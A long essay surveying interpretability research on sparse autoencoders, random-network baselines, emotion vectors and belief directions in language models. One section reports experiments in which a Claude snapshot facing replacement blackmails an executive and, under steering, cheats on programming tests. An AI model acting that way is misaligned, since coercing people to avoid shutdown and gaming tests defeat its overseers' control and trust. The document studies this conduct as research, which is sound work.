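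When Korznikov and colleagues scored the latents' labels, the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. They conclude that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones, and that current tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful units.

The conclusion about the tests seems right, but "match" is too strong, because no single random variant comes close on every measure. The frozen decoder does well at probing but poorly at causal editing, where it scores 0.55. An edit that changed nothing would score around 0.5, because it would fail the first part and pass the second.

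The soft-frozen decoder has the best results overall, but it is also the least random. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $v$ is any direction perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

This vector has length one and meets the constraint, but its cosine similarity with $v$ is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent's cosine with a useful direction can be almost thirty times the typical chance value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has essentially no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary direction, but it may not need to be that close to detect or control a property.

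In 30 statistical comparisons across two models, the fully trained SAE always explained significantly more of the variance. It was also significantly better on probing in 21 comparisons and on causal editing in 20. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining results are weak evidence that the two kinds are equally good.

The comparison shows that some tests barely distinguish a failed SAE from a fully trained one. At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and had a probing score of exactly 0.5, but it scored 0.49 on causal editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained version.

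Probing scores are easy to inflate because the dictionary is so large. Each SAE trained on Gemma had 73,728 latents. If the encoder vectors are random, the best of them will typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with any direction chosen in advance, more than four times the usual size for a random vector. That latent carries some information about the property the direction represents, so its correlation with the property will hold on new texts, even though it is only the best match in a random collection.

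The frozen encoder also gives a rough estimate of $P(S \mid \neg R)$, since about 30% of its latents had labels that scored above 0.7. If latents that don't belong to the model pass this test 30% of the time, passing it multiplies the odds that a latent does belong by at most $1/0.3$, or about 3.3, which is only modest evidence.

### Randomised networks and structure in the data

A partly random SAE tests whether the SAE had to learn anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, tests whether the language model had to, by applying SAEs to transformers with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues report that these SAEs found features even though the transformers had learned nothing.

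*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem affects many interpretability methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had run so many statistical tests that some were positive by chance.

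Correcting for the number of tests solves the salmon's problem but not that of random transformers. Latents in a random network can respond to real patterns, because the patterns are already in the text. A simple case shows how. Suppose an SAE has been trained on activations $x$, and a later layer does nothing except rotate them by a random rotation $Q$. Multiply the encoder matrix by $Q^\top$ on the right, and the decoder matrix and its bias by $Q$ on the left. The latents then have exactly the same activation values as before:

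$$W_{\mathrm{enc}}Q^\top(Qx) + b_{\mathrm{enc}} = W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$$

The reconstruction error is also the same, because rotation doesn't change lengths:

$$\lVert Qx - Q\hat{x}\rVert = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert$$

Each latent is therefore active on the same texts and would get the same label and score, even though the rotation contains nothing learned about language. Real random layers do more than rotate, but the original word's vector remains part of the residual stream. If some words are rare and tend to occur in particular contexts, an SAE can find that sparse structure even if the layers implement no learned algorithm.

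*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing for this by comparing a trained network with many randomised copies. Researchers apply the same method to each copy and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network}}{1 + \text{number of copies}}$$

A low value means that a network without learned weights would be unlikely to produce the result.

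One experiment trained linear probes to detect whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, although the gap grew in later layers. This is plausible for film reviews, because words such as "wonderful" and "boring" reveal the sentiment, and a network with random weights still gives different words different vectors.

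Probes for parts of speech gave a more favourable result, though only the middle layers of BERT beat the randomised copies. The other layers still carried information about parts of speech, but much of it could have come from the identity of each word.

The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The randomised copies kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the last layer. Training the layers therefore improved the prediction, though by less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

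A realist can object that structure from the data may also belong to the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect networks to learn the structure of their training data because this allows them to generalise. A trained model could preserve a pattern in its input and use it to choose its output, which would make the pattern part of its computation. This is true, but an interpretable latent is not evidence of this use if an SAE would also find it in a network that computes nothing useful. Evidence of this use has to come from interventions on the trained model.

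The objection is also weaker for some latents than for others. An SAE trained on a random transformer might have a latent for "lied" and "pretended", which a labelling model might call "deception". It seems much less likely to have one that is active when a husband invents a late meeting, because he can do so in ordinary words. Researchers could retrain the SAE on randomised copies of the chat model and compare the best "deception" latents from the trained and randomised models on lies without telltale words. If only the trained model's latent detected these lies, the model's learned weights must have contributed something.

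### When dense latents disappear

The best evidence for realism comes from dense latents, which are active on at least a tenth of all tokens. SAEs often contain them even though training favours latents that are rarely active. Some researchers regarded dense latents as training artefacts and tried to remove them with extra penalties.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training creates dense latents regardless of its input. They removed the dense latents' subspace from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, and the retrained SAE still had many dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

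This is good evidence that the dense latents depend on something in the activations. The control is not perfect, because it matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of variance. Dense latents are active so often that their subspace may contain far more variance than the control's. The experiment also did not include a randomised network. The activations of a network with random weights could also vary along some directions on almost every token, so this structure may come from the architecture or the text.

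Sun and colleagues have more direct evidence that the model uses some of these directions. Several dense latents lie mostly in a part of activation space that has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Ablating one of their directions changed the entropy of the model's output (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) far more than ablating randomly chosen latents did. The effect shrank when the researchers also froze the model's final rescaling of the activations. The model therefore seems to use the direction to adjust its confidence, and this explanation doesn't depend on anyone's label for the texts that activate the latent.

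Dense latents also show that a direction can be real without it being clear what the direction represents. Many of them come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. One pair from layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model to judge which latent's example texts each continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge found 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These directions may track the current topic, whatever it is, in which case no fixed concept would be the right label.

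### What realists can say about a latent

Realism about individual latents is the view that a latent is one of the variables the model computes with. A realist can say that the deception latent belongs to the model and that the SAE merely revealed it. The controls don't refute realism, but they show that it can't be inferred from the quality of a whole dictionary, since an SAE can score well even when most of its latents are wrong. Each latent needs its own evidence that it reappears, does better than its counterparts in randomised networks, and affects the model's output at ordinary strengths.

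The dense pairs suggest that even a well-supported latent may be the wrong unit. An SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along one line, as with each axis of the weekday circle. The line may belong to the model, but the SAE splits it into two latents. Sun and colleagues add that dense latents may span the right subspace without pointing along the model's true directions, because they are active together so often that other combinations would reconstruct the activations equally well.

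Structural realism fits such cases better. Its standard example is Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory of light. Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in an ether, which does not exist, but his equations survived in later physics. His theory succeeded because it was right about the structure. A structural realist about SAEs would say that the subspace or the relations between latents are real, even if individual latents are not. The unstable latents that span similar subspaces after retraining support this view, as do the dense pairs. The structural realist may say that the deception latent lies in a subspace the model uses, or that its relations to other latents reflect relations in the model.

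However, structure is also easier to find than individual units. A randomly rotated copy of some activations has the same subspaces and relations between latents as the original, so finding this structure again does not show that a layer has learned anything. Structural realists need randomised controls as much as other realists do. They must also say which structure the model uses, or their claim will be too weak to explain the model's behaviour.

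### Claims relative to a method or a purpose

What researchers find may also depend on how they can interact with the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this idea precise. It defines an interpretability task by the questions researchers ask about the network, the explanations they allow, and their measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences that don't matter.

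Its example is a tiny system with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either component is 1. Suppose researchers look for the parts that produce the output and test each candidate by switching off everything else. Keeping only $A$ gives the right output every time, and so does keeping only $B$ or keeping both. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle the choice between $A$ and $B$, because they are equally small and interchangeable.

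The researchers could also set each component to 1 while the input is 0. Setting $A$ to 1 makes the real system output 1, but the explanation that includes only $B$ predicts 0. Likewise, setting $B$ to 1 refutes the explanation that includes only $A$. Only the explanation that includes both components is consistent with both results. Allowing a new kind of intervention therefore changes which explanations are acceptable, even though the system stays the same.

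On this view, researchers can say that the deception latent is the best explanation among sparse sums of directions, for a particular site, set of texts and set of interventions. The claim then includes the choice of method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept something similar despite their realism. They point out that anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear, and they add that the best explanation depends on how much precision the researcher needs.

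Once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, the network determines which explanation is best, so the claim isn't subjective. If some allowed explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only rule out its rivals. A realist may therefore reply that the dependence on method is temporary, and that enough interventions would leave one explanation. They do in the tiny system, but it is unknown whether they would in a large language model, because researchers don't know in advance which interventions would separate the candidates, and the true explanation may not be among those they allow.

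The pragmatic position avoids this dispute by treating an SAE as a tool for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for. SAEs suit this use because they don't require researchers to choose a concept first. A pragmatist may say that the deception latent drew attention to a group of texts that "deception" seems to describe. Researchers can then collect labelled examples, train a probe, and intervene on the model. If the probe works better than the latent, they can discard the latent without losing anything.

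When researchers use an SAE to generate hypotheses, poor results on known concepts are not a serious problem. Nor does it matter much if a latent disappears when the SAE is retrained, provided the latent suggested a good hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, because that work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. The exemption ends once researchers claim that a method is useful, since a benchmark without a random baseline can make a useless method look effective.

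Pragmatists also have to decide whether they want to learn about the texts or the model. If an SAE yields equally good hypotheses when trained on a randomised network, those hypotheses reflect the texts. That may suit a historian searching an archive, but a developer checking whether a chat model represents deception needs evidence about the model.

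## The concept of a state and the state itself

Even if further tests supported all five premises, and the deception latent's direction was how the chat model represents deception, the latent could still be active while the model deceived nobody, as in the earlier example of summarising a spy novel. Describing something as "the model's fear" or "the model's belief" therefore requires more evidence than showing that the model has a concept of fear or represents the claim it is said to believe.

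### Contents and attitudes

Philosophers describe many mental states as propositional attitudes, which combine a content with an attitude towards it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the attitude matters because different attitudes towards the same content lead to different behaviour. For example, someone can believe that it will rain today, want it to rain, fear that it will, or suppose that it will to see what would follow.

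A list of active concepts leaves out how they combine into a proposition and what attitude the model has toward that proposition. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the full proposition leaves out the attitude. A model may represent that banks often deny loans to a certain group because it believes this or because it has this as a goal.

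Fear can appear in either part:

$$\text{Believe}(\text{the customer is afraid}) \qquad\qquad \text{Fear}(\text{the developer will shut me down})$$

The first state is a belief with fear as part of its content, whereas in the second, fear is the attitude and isn't part of the content. A direction that is active when customers are frightened is evidence of the first state, but little evidence for or against the second.

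Character traits raise a similar problem. Chalmers discusses a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic labelled "sycophancy". A model can flatter its users without activating, or even having, a concept of sycophancy, just as a person can be vain without thinking about vanity.

Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which can be inactive. For example, someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a network's activations would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode dispositional ones. A probe reads only activations, so the model may still have a belief that the probe doesn't detect.

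Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, one entry might record the goal of winning, and another a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. An SAE might list "chess", "queen" and "winning" for the same moment. That list would not show whether the program wants to win or expects to. Chalmers doesn't rule out that some latents encode attitudes, but he thinks SAEs are better suited to finding concepts.

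### Vectors for 171 emotions

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2026) is the most detailed attempt to connect emotion directions with behaviour. It reports on the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers started with a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The researchers instructed it to convey the emotion through actions, sensations and dialogue, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual-stream activations within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

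If $\mu_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171}\mu_j$$

This is a difference of means in which the average over all the emotions replaces the opposite class.

The model's activation along these vectors sometimes varied for reasons unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the principal components that explained half the variance in those activations. They then removed these components from each vector, as ablation removes a direction from an activation. This can only remove confounds that also vary among the neutral dialogues. If stories about grief often take place in hospitals and the neutral dialogues never do, the grief vector may still partly represent hospitals.

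The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol, and only the dose changes between prompts. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose became life-threatening. In a related prompt, the user says they feel great after taking 8,000 mg. The "terrified" vector was still more active in late layers than when the dose was 1,000 mg, so it reflected the danger rather than the user's stated mood.

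### Effects on choices

To test whether the vectors affect what the model prefers, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities. They had the model choose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

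They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of the emotion vectors on the words describing the activity. Across activities, the Elo score correlated at 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with that of the "hostile" vector.

The next experiment steered the model on the words for half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity with a lead of $d$ points should win a share of choices equal to

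$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

An activity that gained 212 points would therefore be chosen about 77% of the time over one that previously had the same score, and an activity that lost 303 points would be chosen about 15% of the time. The original correlations closely predicted the steering effects across 35 emotion vectors ($r = 0.85$).

So the vectors can change the model's choices, but this doesn't require the model to be in an emotional state. The researchers added the vector to the words for an activity, which may have led the model to represent that activity as blissful. Similarly, someone who reads a brochure may decide that a holiday would be blissful and book it without feeling any bliss. The steering was also strong, with an added vector half as long as an average activation.

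The experiments on misbehaviour used much weaker steering and applied it throughout a task. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone in this scenario. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a twentieth of the average activation's length raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting that vector or adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to 0%.

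Steering with "desperate" also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against desperation and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated although its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

These results are harder to explain as a change in how the model represents one option. The vector changed what the model did over a long task, roughly as desperation changes what people do. The effects were also more specific than a shift towards bad moods, since adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail. Strong steering towards "angry" led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

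### Whose emotion the vectors represent

Whether the vectors are evidence of the model's own emotions should depend on whose emotions they track. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text being read or written at that point. They wrote prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as an angry complaint that calls for a calm answer. The vectors' values at the end of the user's message were almost uncorrelated with their values just before the reply ($r = 0.11$). The later values predicted the reply's emotional tone much better than the earlier ones did ($r = 0.87$ against 0.59).

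The same vectors also track the emotions of third parties. When a text describes two people with different emotions and later mentions one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again in the later layers. According to Anthropic's summary, the vectors temporarily track the character's emotions while Claude writes a story, and may return to tracking Claude's at the end.

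The researchers looked for representations reserved for particular speakers by generating dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The vectors for the other party's emotion were also similar in both cases, but they were nearly perpendicular to those for the current speaker's. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern. The model therefore seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other one. The researchers found no emotion vectors reserved for Claude, though they say they cannot rule out that such vectors exist.

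Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state with a probe trained to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or discussed something else. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 39% of the time when the speaker discussed a neutral topic and 71% to 83% of the time in the other four conditions, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the 15 emotions. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, and even these activated it only weakly. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They conclude that if the model has lasting emotional states, it probably represents them nonlinearly or keeps them in the stored values its attention components use to look up information from earlier tokens.

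This differs clearly from human emotions, since someone who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. But a transformer can attend to any earlier token when needed, so Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong requirement for it.

This seems partly right. If a model retrieved a fear at every step and the fear affected each choice, the result could be much like a continuous state. But retrieving a record of fear doesn't always mean being afraid, because a person can read in their diary that they were terrified last year and stay calm. To tell these cases apart, one would have to find out how the retrieved information affects the model's later choices.

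### What "functional emotions" claims

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has functional emotions. They mean that it expresses itself and behaves as a person influenced by an emotion might, and that its representations of emotion concepts cause this. They don't claim that it feels anything, has a lasting emotional state, or works the way a human brain does. They suggest interpreting the results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts and that these representations influence behaviour.

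"Functional emotion" therefore names a concept together with its effects. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. An actor's idea of grief may have real effects, such as tears, but the comparison leaves open whether the actor is grieving. It also leaves open whether the model is in an emotional state or only has a concept of one that affects its behavior.

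Sofroniew and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to dismiss the representations as "just" character simulation. The model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever drives the character also drives the model's actions. This is a good reason for a developer to monitor the "desperate" vector, but it doesn't show that the model is desperate.

### Criticism and replications

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the term "functional emotions" is too strong. According to them, emotions mainly serve to interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and to reorganise how the person processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for the whole episode. They don't require a body or conscious feeling, and would accept that a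 language model had emotions if its representations produced sustained changes of this kind across several of its processes.

They find mixed evidence for the first function. Claude responds flexibly to the emotional significance of a situation. But in humans, the same emotion produces different brain activity in different people and contexts, so they think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the meaning of a word than an emotional process. This argument seems weak, because the method averages activations over 1,200 stories for each emotion and would return a single vector however much they varied from story to story.

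Goldenberg and Gross's second argument is better. Sofroniew and colleagues measured what the model wrote and chose, which shows little about whether an emotion vector changes how the model processes everything else. Goldenberg and Gross also claim that no such change occurs, because the computation has the same structure for every token. The structure is fixed, but how much attention each earlier token receives depends on the activations, so steering could narrow the model's attention. Researchers could test this by measuring whether adding the "afraid" vector concentrates attention on threats, and for how long. Until they do, we don't know whether emotion vectors change the model's processing in this way.

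A different criticism concerns how much of the evidence requires a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) represents each story as the average of its words' static vectors, which are the same in every context. The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model from the same prompt.

These averages identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time on new topics, compared with 8% for guessing. Even the vectors for the emotion words, with no stories to learn from, were right 28% to 33% of the time. Forbidding the word "desperate" doesn't remove the other words that tend to appear near it, so successful detection is weak evidence for an emotion concept and even weaker evidence for an emotion. Barenholtz notes that this method can't test the steering results or the Tylenol prompts, in which the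 words hardly change.

In Claude, the direction of greatest variation among the emotion vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the second corresponds roughly to intensity, or arousal. These are also the main dimensions in many psychological accounts of human emotion. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar geometry in Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

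Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories by Claude. The first dimension correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in the original study. The correlation for arousal was nearly the same as in the original (0.67 against 0.66), but Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated, because a separate second dimension for it formed only in later layers and with the full set of emotions. In random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

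Hollowell's replication used the base version of Gemma, a model not yet trained to act as an assistant. It has no assistant character but has much the same map of emotions, so the map can't be evidence that Claude's assistant has emotions of its own. Some of the map was present before the first layer, where the fixed vectors for single tokens gave a correlation of 0.48 for pleasantness but only 0.18 for arousal.

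Hollowell ran no steering experiments, so the causal results, which matter most for functional emotions, still lack a comparable replication. The replication also shares some of the original's limitations. Both studies assume that each emotion is a linear direction, and Sofroniew and colleagues warn that stories written on request may favour stereotypical expressions of emotion.

### When a truth direction would be a belief

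The same question arises for belief. To understand the sentence "Chicago is in Canada", a model has to represent what it means, but it should do so without believing it. The activation's projection onto a truth direction might indicate whether the model accepts the proposition, with the rest of the activation representing the proposition itself.

But the direction could also track whether a statement sounds familiar, whether most people would agree with it, or whether the speaker in the text believes it. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For a truth direction, these conditions are roughly as follows.

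| Condition | What the direction should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Classify statements correctly when the model can be expected to know the answer |
| Coherence | Give logically related statements values that fit together |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way across subjects and phrasings |
| Use | Affect what the model says and does, as a belief would |

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to test, but it can mislead because researchers usually train a probe on whether statements are true, not on whether the model believes them. Chalmers suggests that a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief. A belief direction should then be wrong about the same statements, so a probe that classified them correctly would track the truth better than it tracked the model's beliefs.

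Coherence puts a precise constraint on a probe. Suppose the probe gives a statement $s$ the probability $p(s) = \sigma(w \cdot x_s + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $x_s$ is the activation for $s$. If these probabilities are the model's degrees of belief, those for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The logistic function has the property that $\sigma(a) + \sigma(c) = 1$ only if $c = -a$, so the probe must satisfy

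$$w \cdot x_{\text{not-}s} + b = -(w \cdot x_s + b)$$

The activations for a statement and its negation must lie on opposite sides of the probe's boundary, at equal distances from it. Training on statements without negations does not ensure this. A probe that had learned only that "Chicago" and "Illinois" belong together might assign a probability of 0.9 to "Chicago is in Illinois" and 0.8 to "Chicago is not in Illinois". It would look accurate on statements without negations, but nobody could sensibly hold both degrees of belief.

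Truth probes in the literature have had trouble with coherence and uniformity. Barenholtz cites Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) and Farquhar et al. (2023) as evidence that these probes fail to generalise in basic ways. Levinstein and Herrmann's tests included negated statements of this kind.

Chalmers describes a similar weakness in experiments that edit a fact in a model's weights. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed only some of the inferences that a belief would support.

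The evidence that models use these representations is more encouraging. Marks and Tegmark's interventions along difference-of-means directions changed whether LLaMA-2 models treated statements as true. Chalmers gives the example of a network trained to play Othello. When researchers changed the network's representation of a piece's colour, it made moves that suited the changed board. He considers this stronger evidence for an attitude than successful probing alone.

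But besides changing answers to questions about truth, a belief should combine with different goals to produce different actions. Suppose the sales assistant believes that the car has been in an accident. If its goal is to inform the customer, it should mention the accident, and if its goal is only to sell the car, it may deny that there was one. A belief direction should mark the accident as real in both cases. If the projection onto that direction switched from true to false whenever the model lied, the direction would track what the model was going to say rather than what it believed.

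### A frightened character and the functionalist reply

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by its causal role. On their view, fear is whatever state is typically caused by perceived threats and in turn causes caution, avoidance and a search for safety. A system with a state that plays this role is afraid, whatever the system is made of. Functionalists will therefore say that if a fear vector has the right causes and effects, it makes no sense to ask whether the model has the state or only represents it.

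Chalmers offers a more cautious version for AI systems. He proposes "generalised" attitudes, which have the explanatory role of beliefs and desires but don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another one. He also expects some disputes about what counts as belief to turn out partly verbal, because the word could refer to several related notions.

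The functionalist reply is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that every active fear vector is a case of fear. Suppose a user asks a chat model for a story about Mara, who hides in a cellar while a burglar searches the house. As the model writes, its "afraid" vector is highly active and leads it to say that Mara holds her breath and doesn't dare turn on the light. The vector may seem to have the functional role of fear, because it responds to the threat to Mara and produces her frightened behaviour.

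However, Mara is the one in danger, and the caution is hers. The model doesn't try to end the story, avoid the word "cellar" or protect itself from the burglar. If the user interrupts to ask for a synonym for "damp", it can supply one calmly. In the whole system, the vector helps predict how a frightened person behaves, which is the role of a representation of fear. A functionalist can therefore distinguish the model from its character, as long as he or she considers the vector's whole role and not only its effect on the next few words.

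Researchers could test this by adding the "afraid" vector only while the model writes about Mara, then giving the model an unrelated decision, such as whether to make a risky change to a user's files. If only the story changed, the vector would represent Mara's fear. If the model also became more cautious about the files, that would be some evidence of a more general state, though a frightening story can also make caution a more natural continuation of the text.

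A functionalist can answer that the assistant is a character, like Mara, and that Sofroniew and colleagues found the same vectors operating in both. But Mara's escape happens only in the story, while the assistant can send emails and delete files. When desperation makes the assistant more likely to blackmail someone, it affects real decisions, which is much closer to the role of an emotion than anything in Mara's story.

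But the "desperate" vector was also strongly active when the model read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret. For the desperation to be the assistant's own, the vector's effect on the assistant's decisions would have to depend on the assistant's situation. Researchers could test this by comparing a version of the task in which the assistant is about to be replaced with one in which only the executive is desperate, making sure the vector is equally active before the decision in both. If the assistant resorted to blackmail equally often in both versions, someone else's desperation would be enough to produce the behaviour, and a functionalist would have little reason to call the desperation the assistant's own.

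## From causal effect to the mechanism

Suppose ablating the deception direction on ordinary prompts makes the sales assistant admit the accident, but random changes of the same size do not. Then the direction has a causal effect on the lie. Calling it the mechanism of the lie is a stronger claim, because a mechanism explains how a behaviour comes about.

The earlier definition of a mechanism, as parts and activities organised to produce a behaviour, matches an influential account that the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers want explanations of this kind. In the lie about the car, the parts might be attention components and directions, and one activity might be carrying information about the accident from the note to the position where the answer begins. The organisation determines which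 activities depend on which others.

The deception direction is at most one of these parts. The ablation does not show what produces the activation along the direction, how later layers use it, or why the model makes a false statement rather than changing the subject. The direction may not be part of the mechanism at all. Unplugging a calculator stops it from adding, but the plug plays no role in how it adds. Ablating a direction might likewise stop the lie by disrupting something that every sales pitch needs.

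Mechanisms also have levels. A neuron's firing is one activity in a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues see no reason to call only one of these levels mechanistic. They also recommend studying behaviour in unusual cases, because how a system breaks down can reveal how it works. If the assistant hid accidents but always gave the true mileage, a general mechanism for deception would be less plausible.

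### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes claims about a network's organisation precise enough to test. It starts with a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. A network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and a short algorithm is a causal model with only a few variables.

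Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's values, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ stands for the values that all the network's variables take under intervention $i$. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, the two models match if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

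for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm. The match is a constructive abstraction if each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of network variables and no two groups overlap.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to people and other animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs exhibit the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm uses XNOR, the function that returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise:

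$$B_1 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \qquad B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4), \qquad C = \mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$$

Their hand-built network for this task has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. If all inputs are 0 or 1, $p$ is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, and $q$ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q - p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output is

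$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\bigr)$$

The answer is yes if $y$ is 0 and no if it is greater. (The 0.99 needs its minus sign, since with a plus sign two unmatched pairs would give 1.98 and the wrong answer.)

| First pair | Second pair | $p$ | $q$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
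| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

To match the algorithm to the network, let $B_1$ be 1 when $h_1 = h_2$ and $B_2$ be 1 when $h_3 = h_4$. Suppose we start with an input on which neither pair matches and replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from an input whose first pair matches. This changes $p$ from 1 to 0, so $y$ rises from 0 to 0.01 and the answer changes from yes to no. The algorithm also gives no when we make the corresponding change, setting $B_1$ to 1 while $B_2$ stays at 0.

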